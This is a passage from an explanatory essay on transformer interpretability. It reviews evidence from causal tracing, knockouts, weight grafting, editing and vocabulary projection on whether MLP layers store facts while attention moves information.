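# Do attention layers move information while MLP layers store facts?

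## What attention and MLP layers do, and what the claim says

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Given some text, a transformer computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It alternates between attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which many papers call feed-forward networks. Both kinds of layer consist mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Whatever a model retains from its training text must be somewhere in its weights.

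A widely taught account says that attention layers carry information from one word to another, while MLP layers store facts. This matters in practice because an engineer who wants to correct an outdated fact in a model, or remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, has to choose which weights to change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists knowledge editing via localisation among the safety applications of research into the inner workings of neural networks.

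### One prompt, followed through the model

The expected continuation of the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" is "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used almost the same words in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, their study of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, let each of the eight words here be one token. A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers; d is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, going by the model sizes in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024). From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Layers do not replace this vector. Each one reads it, computes something from it and adds the result:

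new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

GPT-2 XL repeats this through 48 blocks, each with one attention layer and one MLP. After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The last token in our prompt is "of", so "Seattle" has to reach the residual stream at that position.

An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel (25 in GPT-2 XL), and each head has two pairs of weight matrices. The query-key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine where the head reads. For the current position i and each position j up to i, the head takes the dot product of W_Q x_i and W_K x_j, where x is the residual stream at that position. A softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights A_ij that add up to 1. The value-output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head writes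 once it has read. Its output at position i is

Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

The head multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed learned matrix, W_O W_V, and takes a weighted average of the results. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the two pairs of matrices have separable roles. If we record the attention weights A in one run and hold them fixed in another, the head's output becomes a linear function of the vectors it reads.

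The MLP works on one position at a time. A first matrix expands the vector from d numbers to, usually, 4d. A nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, acts on each of them, and a second matrix brings the result back to d numbers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write this as a sum (leaving out constant terms):

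MLP(x) = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

Here k_i is a row of the first matrix, v_i the matching row of the second, and f the nonlinearity. When x points in the direction of k_i, the MLP adds a good deal of v_i to the stream; when it does not, the MLP adds little or none. In this form the layer looks like an associative memory, a device that returns a stored output vector when it receives the matching input vector. Each MLP in GPT-2 XL has room for 6,400 such pairs. (These "keys" and "values" have nothing to do with the matrices of the same name in attention.)

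On the standard account, the model processes the prompt in roughly three steps. First, a head in an early layer copies "Space" from the previous position to "Needle". Next, an MLP in a later layer, with a key that responds to "Space" and "Needle" together, adds the corresponding value, "Seattle", to the residual stream at "Needle". Finally, a head in a still later layer copies "Seattle" from "Needle" to "of". *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives the same idealised sequence for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays", with basketball as the fact.

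In models of this type, a position can read only from itself and from earlier positions, so nothing computed at "Needle" can depend on the words "is in the city of". An MLP that supplies the fact at the last subject token (the final token of the subject's name) therefore can't use those words to choose which fact to supply. It would have to add the tower's city along with its height, opening date and whatever else the model has learned about it, and later layers would have to select the relevant fact. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the process this way for the Golden Gate Bridge, with a single active direction in the MLP bringing out San Francisco, 1937 and the designer's name all at once.

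### What the design guarantees and what it leaves open

Part of this account follows from the architecture and needs no experiment. An MLP processes each position separately, so attention is the only part of a standard transformer that passes information between positions. Without attention, the vector at "of" would depend only on the word "of" and its place in the sentence, and the model would give the same continuation for the Space Needle as for the Eiffel Tower. Textbook descriptions often go no further than this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes attention as moving information between positions and MLPs as transforming each token's representation, which is what the equations do.

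The claim that MLP weights store the facts is an empirical claim about what training does, and the equations do not imply it. The value-output matrices in attention are learned weights too, and they transform what they copy. If W_O W_V were close to the identity matrix, the head would pass on what it reads unchanged. But training could also produce a matrix that maps the direction for "Space Needle" to the direction for "Seattle". Such a head would supply the fact while moving information, with no MLP involved. Meng and colleagues justify treating an MLP matrix as a memory by observing that any linear map W can hold a set of key vectors K and value vectors V, if one solves WK ≈ V. This is also true of W_O W_V. Beckmann acknowledges in a footnote that heads can recall facts through their value and output projections.

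In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found a small example of a fact stored outside MLP layers. They trained models with attention layers but no MLPs and read the strongest associations directly off the weights. Most of these associations were copying; by their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were largely copying heads. In one of the other associations, when "Israel" appeared earlier in the text and the current token was "K", a head raised the probability of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

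An attention head does have restrictions that an MLP lacks. It passes everything through a narrow channel, often 64 or 128 numbers wide, and its only nonlinearity is the softmax. Its query-key matrices relate the current token to the token it reads, and its value-output matrices relate the token it reads to the output, but no part of the head relates all three. Elhage and colleagues show that, as a result, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This makes it awkward for a head to store a fact triple, which consists of a subject, relation and object (Space Needle, located in, Seattle), because a head that reads the subject will write the same thing whichever relation the sentence is about. But an MLP at the last subject token has the same limitation, since the relation has not appeared yet, so this limitation does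 not by itself rule out heads as a store of facts.

The division between attention and MLP layers leaves out the embedding and unembedding matrices, which may also store facts. Even with every layer removed, these matrices together link each token to the tokens likely to follow it. Elhage and colleagues give "Barack" followed by "Obama" as an example of an association that this direct path helps to represent.

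### The baseline from counting weights

The MLP has twice as many weights as the attention layer in a standard block, so it would hold most of the block's facts even if neither layer specialised and training spread facts evenly over all the weights. In a block of width d, the query, key, value and output matrices have d² weights each, taken over all heads, for a total of 4d². The MLP has two matrices of d × 4d, for a total of 8d². In GPT-2 XL, this comes to about 10.2 million attention weights and 20.5 million MLP weights per block. Geva and colleagues used the MLP's two-thirds share of the weights to argue that researchers had studied MLP layers too little.

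Evidence for specialisation would therefore have to show that MLPs hold more than two thirds of a model's facts. A finding that they hold 65% would be evidence against it, even though MLPs would still store most of the facts. The baseline should arguably be higher, because half of the attention weights are query-key weights, which determine where a head reads and don't directly contribute to what it writes. If only the weights that shape the written content count as possible storage, the MLP has 8d² weights and attention has 2d², so an even spread would put 80% of the facts in the MLP.

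In many recent models the imbalance is far greater. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many MLPs and sends each token through only a few of them. This multiplies the MLP weights without changing the attention layers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the breakdown of weights for two such models.

| Model | Attention weights | MLP weights | MLP share of the two |
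|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (from the formula) | 0.49 billion | 0.98 billion | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.64 billion | 19.12 billion | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.96 billion | 114.71 billion | 99% |

For gpt-oss-120b, "most facts are in the MLPs" would be true on almost any theory, so comparing how much each kind of layer stores per weight is more informative.

### Where the picture came from

This picture comes from two separate sources, which a third paper combined. Geva and colleagues supplied the MLP half. They noticed that the feed-forward equation is nearly identical to that of an earlier design called a neural memory. They also found that individual keys in a trained model respond to patterns a person can recognise, though these were more often phrases and topics than facts about named things.

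The attention half of the claim came from Elhage and colleagues, who wrote that "the fundamental action of attention heads is moving information". They studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and described their limited success with MLP layers as a major weakness of the work. Later authors cite the paper for the idea that attention moves information, but it studied attention without MLPs, so it never compared the two as places to store facts, and it also contains the Knesset example.

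Meng and colleagues combined the two halves of the claim in 2022. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take a vector that encodes the subject and output the subject's memorised properties, and that attention in higher layers then copies the sum of these outputs to the last token. They presented this as a hypothesis consistent with both earlier papers, and supported it with causal tracing (damaging the input, restoring one internal activation at a time, and measuring how much of the right answer returns). The hypothesis is narrower than the slogan that grew out of it, because it specifies particular layers and a particular token as well as a type of layer.

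Versions of the claim still appear in recent papers. Beckmann and Queloz, in a paper that also serves as an introduction for philosophers, describe attention heads as routers and place factual recall "primarily in the MLP layers". *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, lists as its hypothesis H1 that feed-forward layers encode knowledge. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) follows earlier work in holding that feed-forward layers store factual associations, mainly in the lower and middle layers, but treats the resulting split between knowledge and reasoning as something to test. In November 2026, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy reported in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* a "functional division of labor" in small transformers, where attention heads convey which sequence the model is processing and MLPs store the sequences.

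### A strict claim and a moderate one

These authors do not all mean the same thing. The strict version of the claim is that MLP weights store facts and attention only moves information. A single well-established case of a fact stored in the attention weights of an ordinary trained model would refute it. The moderate version is that MLP weights hold most facts in ordinary trained models and attention weights hold some. Refuting this version would take more than a single example, because it requires measuring how much each part holds and comparing that with the baseline.

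Beckmann and Queloz hold the moderate claim, if their footnotes are taken into account. They acknowledge that attention heads recall information while routing it, but argue that MLPs are the primary place for recall because their projections are larger and make up more than two thirds of a model's parameters. This is a weak argument about where facts are, because it would hold equally well in a model where training had spread facts evenly across its parameters.

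### Three tests of "stored here"

"Stored" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from papers using different tests for it. In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) take their criteria from neuroscience, where researchers have long looked for the physical trace of a memory. By these criteria, a component of the weights stores a network's ability to recognise cats if removing it makes the network lose that ability but still recognise its other categories, and adding it to an untrained network lets that network recognise cats. Most other experiments in the literature apply one of three tests, two of which match these criteria.

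The removal test checks whether the model loses the answer without the weights in question. On its own, it can't distinguish weights that store a fact from weights that only move it. If we delete the head that carries "Seattle" from "Needle" to "of", the answer disappears even if that head stored nothing. For example, when Nguyen and colleagues held attention weights at zero throughout training, the models failed to learn their training sequences at all, yet they conclude from other experiments that the memories are in the MLPs. The test can also miss weights that do store a fact. If a model holds the fact in two places, removing either one may change nothing.

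The transfer test checks whether moving weights into another model also moves the answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, then switched to a fresh set of strings until the models had forgotten the old ones. In the final model, they restored the MLP weights saved just before the switch and kept the later attention weights. This hybrid recalled the old strings better than chance. Since the later attention weights came from a model that had forgotten those strings, the recall must depend at least partly on the old MLP weights. To show that attention stored none of the strings, one would also want to test the reverse hybrid, with the old attention weights and the new MLP weights. Random bits are also very different from facts about towers.

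In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) refined the idea for real language models. They fine-tuned four models on made-up facts about films and actors, then ran the original models with the fine-tuned weights swapped in only at chosen token positions. Swapping at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the new knowledge. Swapping everywhere except those two places restored almost none of it. The method can test both sufficiency and necessity, and it can swap a single matrix as well as all the weights at a position.

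Researchers can also write facts into an MLP by hand. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) constructs MLPs that hold a chosen set of facts and shows that they can still recall those facts inside a transformer block, where attention delivers only a noisy version of the stored key. This construction demonstrates that an MLP can store facts, but not that ordinary training puts them there.

In the editing test, researchers change a model's weights and see whether its answer changes. This test has the most obvious practical appeal, but its results are also the easiest to over-interpret. Someone could alter the unembedding matrix so that the direction for "Seattle" produces the word "Paris". The model would then place the Space Needle in Paris, but this wouldn't show that the unembedding had stored the Space Needle's location. The edit would also change the answer for every other Seattle landmark, which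 is why a serious version of the test includes a check that unrelated answers stay the same. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied edits to a model's internal representations. They searched for the best possible edit at a given location in the model, and found that at randomly chosen locations it could work as well as retraining the whole model for the same behaviour. They concluded that a successful local edit gives "little to no evidence" that the location encodes the behaviour.

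Where an edit to a model's weights works is also a separate question from what a component can store and what it does store. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked. Once the choice of layer was accounted for, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in edit success.

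Causal tracing changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, but not its weights, so it is not one of the three tests. Nief and colleagues explain that an activation at one layer already contains everything earlier layers added to the stream, so restoring or overwriting it cannot show whether the component at that point supplied the fact or only passed it along.

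## Tracing where a fact is recalled in a running model

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to develop their hypothesis about middle-layer MLPs, and researchers still use the method to choose which layers to edit.

### Three runs of one prompt

Meng and colleagues run the model three times on each prompt. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in the city of" as usual, and the researchers save the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output at every token and layer.

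The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, "Space" and "Needle", before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, which is usually enough to hide what the sentence is about. The model then runs normally on the damaged input, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.

The restored run repeats the corrupted run with one change. At a chosen token and layer, the researchers replace the damaged vector with the one they saved from the clean run, and let all later computation continue from there. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector must carry something that the rest of the model can turn into the answer. Two differences summarise the outcome:

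total effect = P_clean(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

indirect effect = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

Repeating the restored run for every token and layer, then averaging the results over many statements, shows where the model's answer depends on what it computed about the subject.

For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues used 1,000 statements that the model completes correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right token from 27.0% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The map had two strong regions. One was in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model's answer is computed from that position. The other was in the middle layers at the last subject token. Restoring a single vector at that token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss.

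Both kinds of layer contribute to that vector. To separate their contributions, Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs, ten consecutive layers at a time because restoring a single layer did almost nothing. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points, for a window centred on layer 17, while the attention effect reached only 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring ten attention outputs around layer 32 raised the probability of the right answer to 16.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

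The MLP effect at the subject is thus about four times the attention effect, in a model with twice as many MLP weights as attention weights. These two ratios don't show that the MLPs hold more than their share of facts. An indirect effect measures how much one answer depends on a group of outputs, and it has no fixed relation to the amount of information in the weights that produced them. The ten-layer window also covers a fifth of the model's depth, so we can learn little from the map about any particular layer.

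Individual facts also vary a good deal around these averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive computation about the manufacturer happened at "Windows", and "Player" contributed little. The answer that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo did not depend on the word "Electric". For Madame de Montesson's place of death, the answer seemed to come mainly from "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of anything about her. A correct completion therefore does not always mean that the model remembered a fact.

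### Severing one kind of layer

To check the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues repeated the restoration while keeping it from affecting the MLPs at the last subject token. They restored the clean residual stream at that token but held its MLP outputs at their corrupted values. They call this severing the MLPs.

With the MLPs severed, restoring a clean vector in the lowest layers lost its effect, while restoring one higher up worked about as well as before. Severing attention produced no such contrast. This suggests that a clean vector in a low layer identifies the subject but does not contain the answer, and that MLPs in the middle layers must process it before it contains what the model needs.

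The pattern was less clear in two larger models, GPT-J (6 billion weights) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). MLPs still had a large role at the last subject token, but attention in the first few layers stood out more than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention weights might store more of the facts in these models, or that the models, which have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL (28 and 44), might have to process the subject's name in one or two layers instead of many. The tracing results fit both explanations, but the first would weaken the claim that MLP layers store facts, while the second would not.

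### Knockouts and the three-step account

Restoration shows what is enough to bring an answer back. A knockout tests what the model needs, by removing something from an otherwise normal run. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used knockouts on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each. (Mor Geva was also first author of the paper that described MLPs as key-value memories.)

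Geva and colleagues first blocked attention from the last position to the subject by setting the attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weights exactly zero. They did this over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because if only one layer is blocked, the information may already have moved between the positions at an earlier layer. Blocking the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention from the last position to the other words in the prompt, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier. So the last position receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

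The researchers next examined what the vector at the last subject token contains by the time the last position reads it. They multiplied this vector by the unembedding matrix, as though it were the model's final vector, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". After removing common words, they measured what share of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share, called the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2 XL, the rate was only 4.1% for the average of the subject's raw token embeddings, so most of this information is added after the embedding matrix.

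To find out where, they zeroed either the MLP or the attention outputs at the last subject token in ten consecutive layers. Removing early MLP outputs cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. This is stronger evidence for the MLPs than the restoration results, because the model ran on undamaged prompts. But the attributes rate counts words related to the subject, whether or not they answer the question. Reading a middle-layer vector through the unembedding also only approximates its contents.

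Finally, Geva and colleagues examined what each layer adds at the last position. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector whose top-scoring token was the model's eventual answer. At least one MLP did so in 31.3%. Together these results give an account of recall in three steps:

1. Early MLPs enrich the vector at the last subject token with many attributes of the subject.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last position.
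3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract one attribute from the enriched subject.

The last step evidently goes beyond the copying that Meng and colleagues proposed. On average, the answer ranked about 1,000th among the tokens suggested by the subject's vector, but first in the attention layer's output. The head's weights may contain part of the fact. Alternatively, the answer may already have been in the subject's vector in a form that the unembedding cannot decode, and the head may have converted it into a form that the unembedding can decode.

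This account is still the usual starting point for research on recall. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a version of it as the "canonical picture". *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses it to make a model's answers more accurate. The method sets the outputs of consecutive MLPs to zero and favours the candidate answers that lose the most probability as a result. Its developers chose MLPs after finding in their own experiments that knocking them out affected factual answers more than knocking out attention did.

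### Models in which early attention matters more

Most of the early evidence came from the GPT family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the experiments on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 correctly completed prompts. LLaMA models are Meta's open models, and Qwen models are Alibaba's. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen and LLaMA models that the company DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model, so they aren't an independent family.

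In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the restoration effect was again concentrated in early MLPs at the last subject token. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on it, the effect was concentrated in early attention. For each kind of layer, Choe and colleagues severed the layers where the effect was most concentrated and measured how much of it disappeared. But this test showed nothing unusual about the Qwen models.

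| Model | Main early site by restoration | Effect lost on severing attention | Effect lost on severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | MLP | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attention | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, attention matters most in GPT-2 XL, the model the MLP account was originally based on, and least in the two models where the restoration results suggested that attention was important.

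Choe and colleagues explain the conflict by noting that if one attention route between positions is cut, information can travel by another, whereas an MLP works on a single position and has no detour. The design of the severing test suggests a more specific reason. When the researchers repair the vector at "Needle", the vector at "Space" stays noisy. Attention at "Needle" therefore reads a noisy "Space" whether or not they sever it, so severing can remove little beyond what it reads from "Needle" itself. Restoring an attention output, by contrast, brings information about "Space" into the damaged run, because the saved output comes from a run in which "Space" was clean. A severing test can therefore easily miss attention that gathers information from the rest of the name, which a restoration test is well suited to detect.

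Choe and colleagues also ran a knockout, which avoids this problem because it leaves the prompt intact. They set the outputs of five consecutive attention layers or MLPs to zero at the last subject token, and measured the effect with a variant of the attributes rate that also accepts words with similar meanings. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, removing early MLPs caused the large drop in this rate. In the two Qwen-based models, removing early attention also caused a large drop. The knockout therefore supports the restoration result, since it shows that recall in these models depends on early attention.

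Results across the larger set of models do not closely follow model family. GPT-2 Large showed a marked early attention effect under restoration. LLaMA-3.2-3B showed none under restoration, but its attributes rate fell when the researchers removed early attention. In the other Qwen models, early MLPs and early attention both contributed. The DeepSeek models mostly resembled the models they came from, although the 7-billion-weight model gave inconsistent results.

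Choe and colleagues examined design features including MLP width, number of heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none explains why the Qwen models differ from the rest. The results are also evidence against the suggestion that models with few layers need more early attention, since GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers and shows no clear early attention effect.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, found a similar pattern with a larger sample, tracing Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts. MLPs had their strongest effect in the middle layers at the last subject token, as in earlier studies. Attention's effect peaked in roughly layers 1 to 5, at both the middle and last subject tokens, and then declined sharply. Liu and colleagues conclude that attention layers are also an important store of facts, and they built an editing method that changes both kinds of layer.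 Their tracing does not establish this, because early attention would also produce a peak at the middle tokens if it were processing the name piece by piece.

### Tracings from 2026

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) puts the Qwen result in context by tracing where facts are recalled in LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, and each position can read the text on both sides of it.

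In all four models, the main early site was the MLPs in the early and middle layers at the last subject token. Qwen2.5-7B and Dream also showed a secondary early attention effect. Dream started from the weights of a Qwen2.5 model, so it probably inherited the pattern. Three groups have found early attention effects in Qwen2.5-7B, and they disagree mainly about how important those effects are. The stronger claim, that attention matters more than MLPs for recall, is best supported in the 1.5-billion-weight models.

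In an ordinary language model, the last subject token is the first position that can attend to the whole name, so recall would be expected there. In LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, every token of the name can attend to every other and to the question, yet the main recall site was still the last subject token. The effect was weaker, however. For facts that the models predicted with similar confidence, Park and Jo found that LLaDA's peak was only 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's. They conclude that recall in diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions.

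*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines LLaDA-8B more closely and finds that attention and MLP layers work together. Nearly all of attention's effect comes from the first attention layer. Restoring that layer's output along with the outputs of the next eight MLPs scores 0.943, about the same as restoring everything in the early layers (0.936). Restoring either part alone scores lower. These results are consistent with attention first assembling the subject's name and the MLPs then looking it up, though other divisions of labour could produce the same numbers.

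In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) traced Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model, to choose which layers to edit. They found the largest gap between severing the MLPs and severing attention in layers 3 to 10, which again points to early MLPs. This is weaker evidence about attention than it seems, because a severing test can reveal little about information gathered from other tokens.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) question the assumption, shared by all these studies, that recall happens in one region of the model. Using 2,000 prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they first tested how early the processing of the subject could stop. They froze the subject's vectors by copying them from one layer into all later layers. On average, the model still gave the right answer when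 they froze the vectors after about layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen, which agrees with the earlier finding that enrichment happens early.

Hochman and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of layers that could produce the answer. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they passed her vectors through the chosen layers only, and gave all the layers in between the vectors of someone else, such as Bill Gates. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For about 80% of facts, a second set of layers, usually deeper in the model, could produce the same answer. They call the view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". Their experiment treats each block as a unit, so it can't separate the contributions of attention and MLPs, and they acknowledge that the model may never use the second set in a normal run. But such alternatives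 would make knockouts harder to interpret, because the model can still produce an answer after losing a layer that normally helps to produce it.

### Joining a name or storing a fact

The early attention effect is the main challenge that tracing poses to the MLP account, but it can be explained in a way that fits that account. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) points out that a model cannot connect "Space" with Seattle until it has read "Needle", since the phrase could have continued as "Space Jam" or "Space Station". Attention has to combine the two words at "Needle" before any layer can look up the tower, because no other component can. Early attention might therefore be essential to recall without storing anything about the Space Needle.

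There is good independent evidence that early attention gathers information from nearby earlier tokens. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that heads in early layers give an unusually large share of their attention to the previous five positions. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that when a model splits a word into two tokens, attention from the second token to the first peaks in layers 2 and 3, then falls by up to about 90%. For single-token words, the early peak of attention to the preceding token is much lower. From about layer 3 or 4, MLPs appear to retrieve a representation of the complete word.

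In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) transplanted activations between paired prompts to test the causal roles of attention and MLP layers. In Llama2-7B, attention in layer 1 sends a signal from the earlier pieces of a word to the last piece, and the MLP in the same layer combines that signal with what is already at the last piece. They found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families. The process takes 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, which marks positions inside the attention calculation, and 5 to 10 layers in models that add a learned vector for each position.

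Position encoding may explain why GPT-2 differs from GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. GPT-2 uses learned position vectors, while GPT-J and GPT-NeoX use rotary encoding, which should let them process a name in fewer layers and produce a sharper early attention peak. Position encoding does not explain why Qwen differs from LLaMA, because both use rotary encoding.

Restoring or knocking out an attention head's output cannot show whether the head joins the words of a name or stores a fact about the thing named. Suppose an early attention head at "Needle" supplies only the information that the previous word was "Space". Restoring its output in a corrupted run gives the later MLPs what they need to identify the tower, and the probability of "Seattle" rises. The probability also rises if the head's value-output matrices themselves turn "Space" into something that promotes "Seattle". Removing the output lowers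 the probability in both cases.

Choe and colleagues tried to rule out name-joining by building 100 prompts with single-token subjects and repeating the restoration on them. The Qwen-based models still showed more concentrated early attention effects than the GPT family, and the researchers conclude that this is an intrinsic property of the models. The experiment counts against name-joining as the whole explanation, since a one-token name has no pieces to join. Noise is added only to the subject's token, so any change in the attention output at that position must come from the head's use of that token's own vector.

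Even so, this does not show that the head stores a fact. A head that reads its own position and writes back a clean copy of the subject's identity would have the same effect, because MLPs could then look the subject up as usual. The severing results somewhat favour this explanation. If early attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B supplied the facts directly, disabling the MLPs after attention had finished should do limited damage, but severing the most important MLPs removed 84% of the effect. A more direct test would be to restore only the early attention outputs while holding the MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. Any recovery would then have to come from what attention wrote, with no contribution from those MLPs.

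The same doubt applies to the MLPs, though researchers raise it less often. According to Busigin and Pinter, an early MLP combines the pieces of a word. An MLP that turns "Space" and "Needle" into a representation of one particular tower would be just as necessary for recall as an MLP that adds "Seattle", so restoring its output would help and removing it would hurt. The 88% fall in the attributes rate does not show which role the MLPs play, because a model that fails to identify the subject will also fail to produce words related to it. Later weights, including those of the heads that extract the answer, could in principle supply the city.

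These experiments show that, in most of the models tested, recall depends heavily on what early and middle MLPs write at the last subject token, and in some models also on early attention there. Finding which weights contain the link between the tower and its city requires examining the weights themselves. Geva and colleagues did this for the heads that extract answers at the last position. For about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, they found a head whose weights paired the subject with the attribute.

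## What single attention heads and neurons contain

To find out which weights link a tower to its city, researchers need a way to read weights. The most common is vocabulary projection, the method behind the attributes rate. Researchers multiply a vector by the unembedding matrix and see which words score highest. This works on weights as well as activations because every layer writes to the same residual stream, and researchers can read weights this way without running the model on a prompt.

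### Reading weights as words

In an MLP, researchers project the value vectors onto the vocabulary. Token t's score for the value v_i is u_t · v_i, where u_t is the unembedding's row for t. If "Seattle" and "Tacoma" had the highest scores, the MLP would promote those words whenever the key k_i responds. A stronger response multiplies all the scores by the same number, so their order stays the same.

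An attention head has no fixed set of outputs, because what it writes depends on what it reads. Researchers therefore project it at both ends:

G(s, t) = u_t · W_O W_V e_s

Here e_s is the embedding of a token s that the head might read, and G(s, t) is the resulting score for t. The row of G for "Needle" gives how strongly the head would promote each token after reading "Needle". GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so G has about 2.5 billion entries for each head.

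Both projections can miss information. They assume that every layer represents words in the same way as the final layer, which is doubtful for early layers. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) point out in *InversionView* that the projections also give only single tokens, so a vector that stands for an idea with no one-word name may produce a meaningless list. Another vector might have no direct effect on the output but activate a key in a later MLP, which then adds the answer. For heads, G describes reading a raw embedding, but a head in a late layer reads a vector that dozens of earlier layers have changed. A weight that looks like noise may therefore still hold information. A readable mapping shows that the weights would produce the answer from the word alone, but not that the model relies on them to do so.

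Huang and colleagues propose reading activations differently, by training a second model to generate inputs that produce nearly the same activation and then looking for what those inputs have in common. In a small transformer that counts how often a letter appears in a string, they found that attention passed on the count but mostly dropped the identity of the letter. This method shows what an activation contains, but not which weights supplied it.

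### The evidence for keys and values

In their 2020 paper on key-value memories, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer and found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every key and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, they more often concerned meaning. For example, one key in the top layer responded to passages about television shows.

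The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues projected each value onto the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the word that came next in the passage its key responded to most. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate rose quickly, to 3.5%. Random guessing would succeed 0.0004% of the time, so chance does not explain the matches, but even in the upper layers more than 96% of the values failed the test. Some may have failed because the projection did not show what they encode, which is how Geva and colleagues explain the result for the lower layers.

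A single pair also rarely determines the layer's output. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual pair. When a pair's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. None of these experiments involved asking the model for a fact.

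Researchers are again interested in reading these pairs directly. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations into more readable parts. The model's own pairs were nearly as easy to interpret as those features.

### Knowledge neurons

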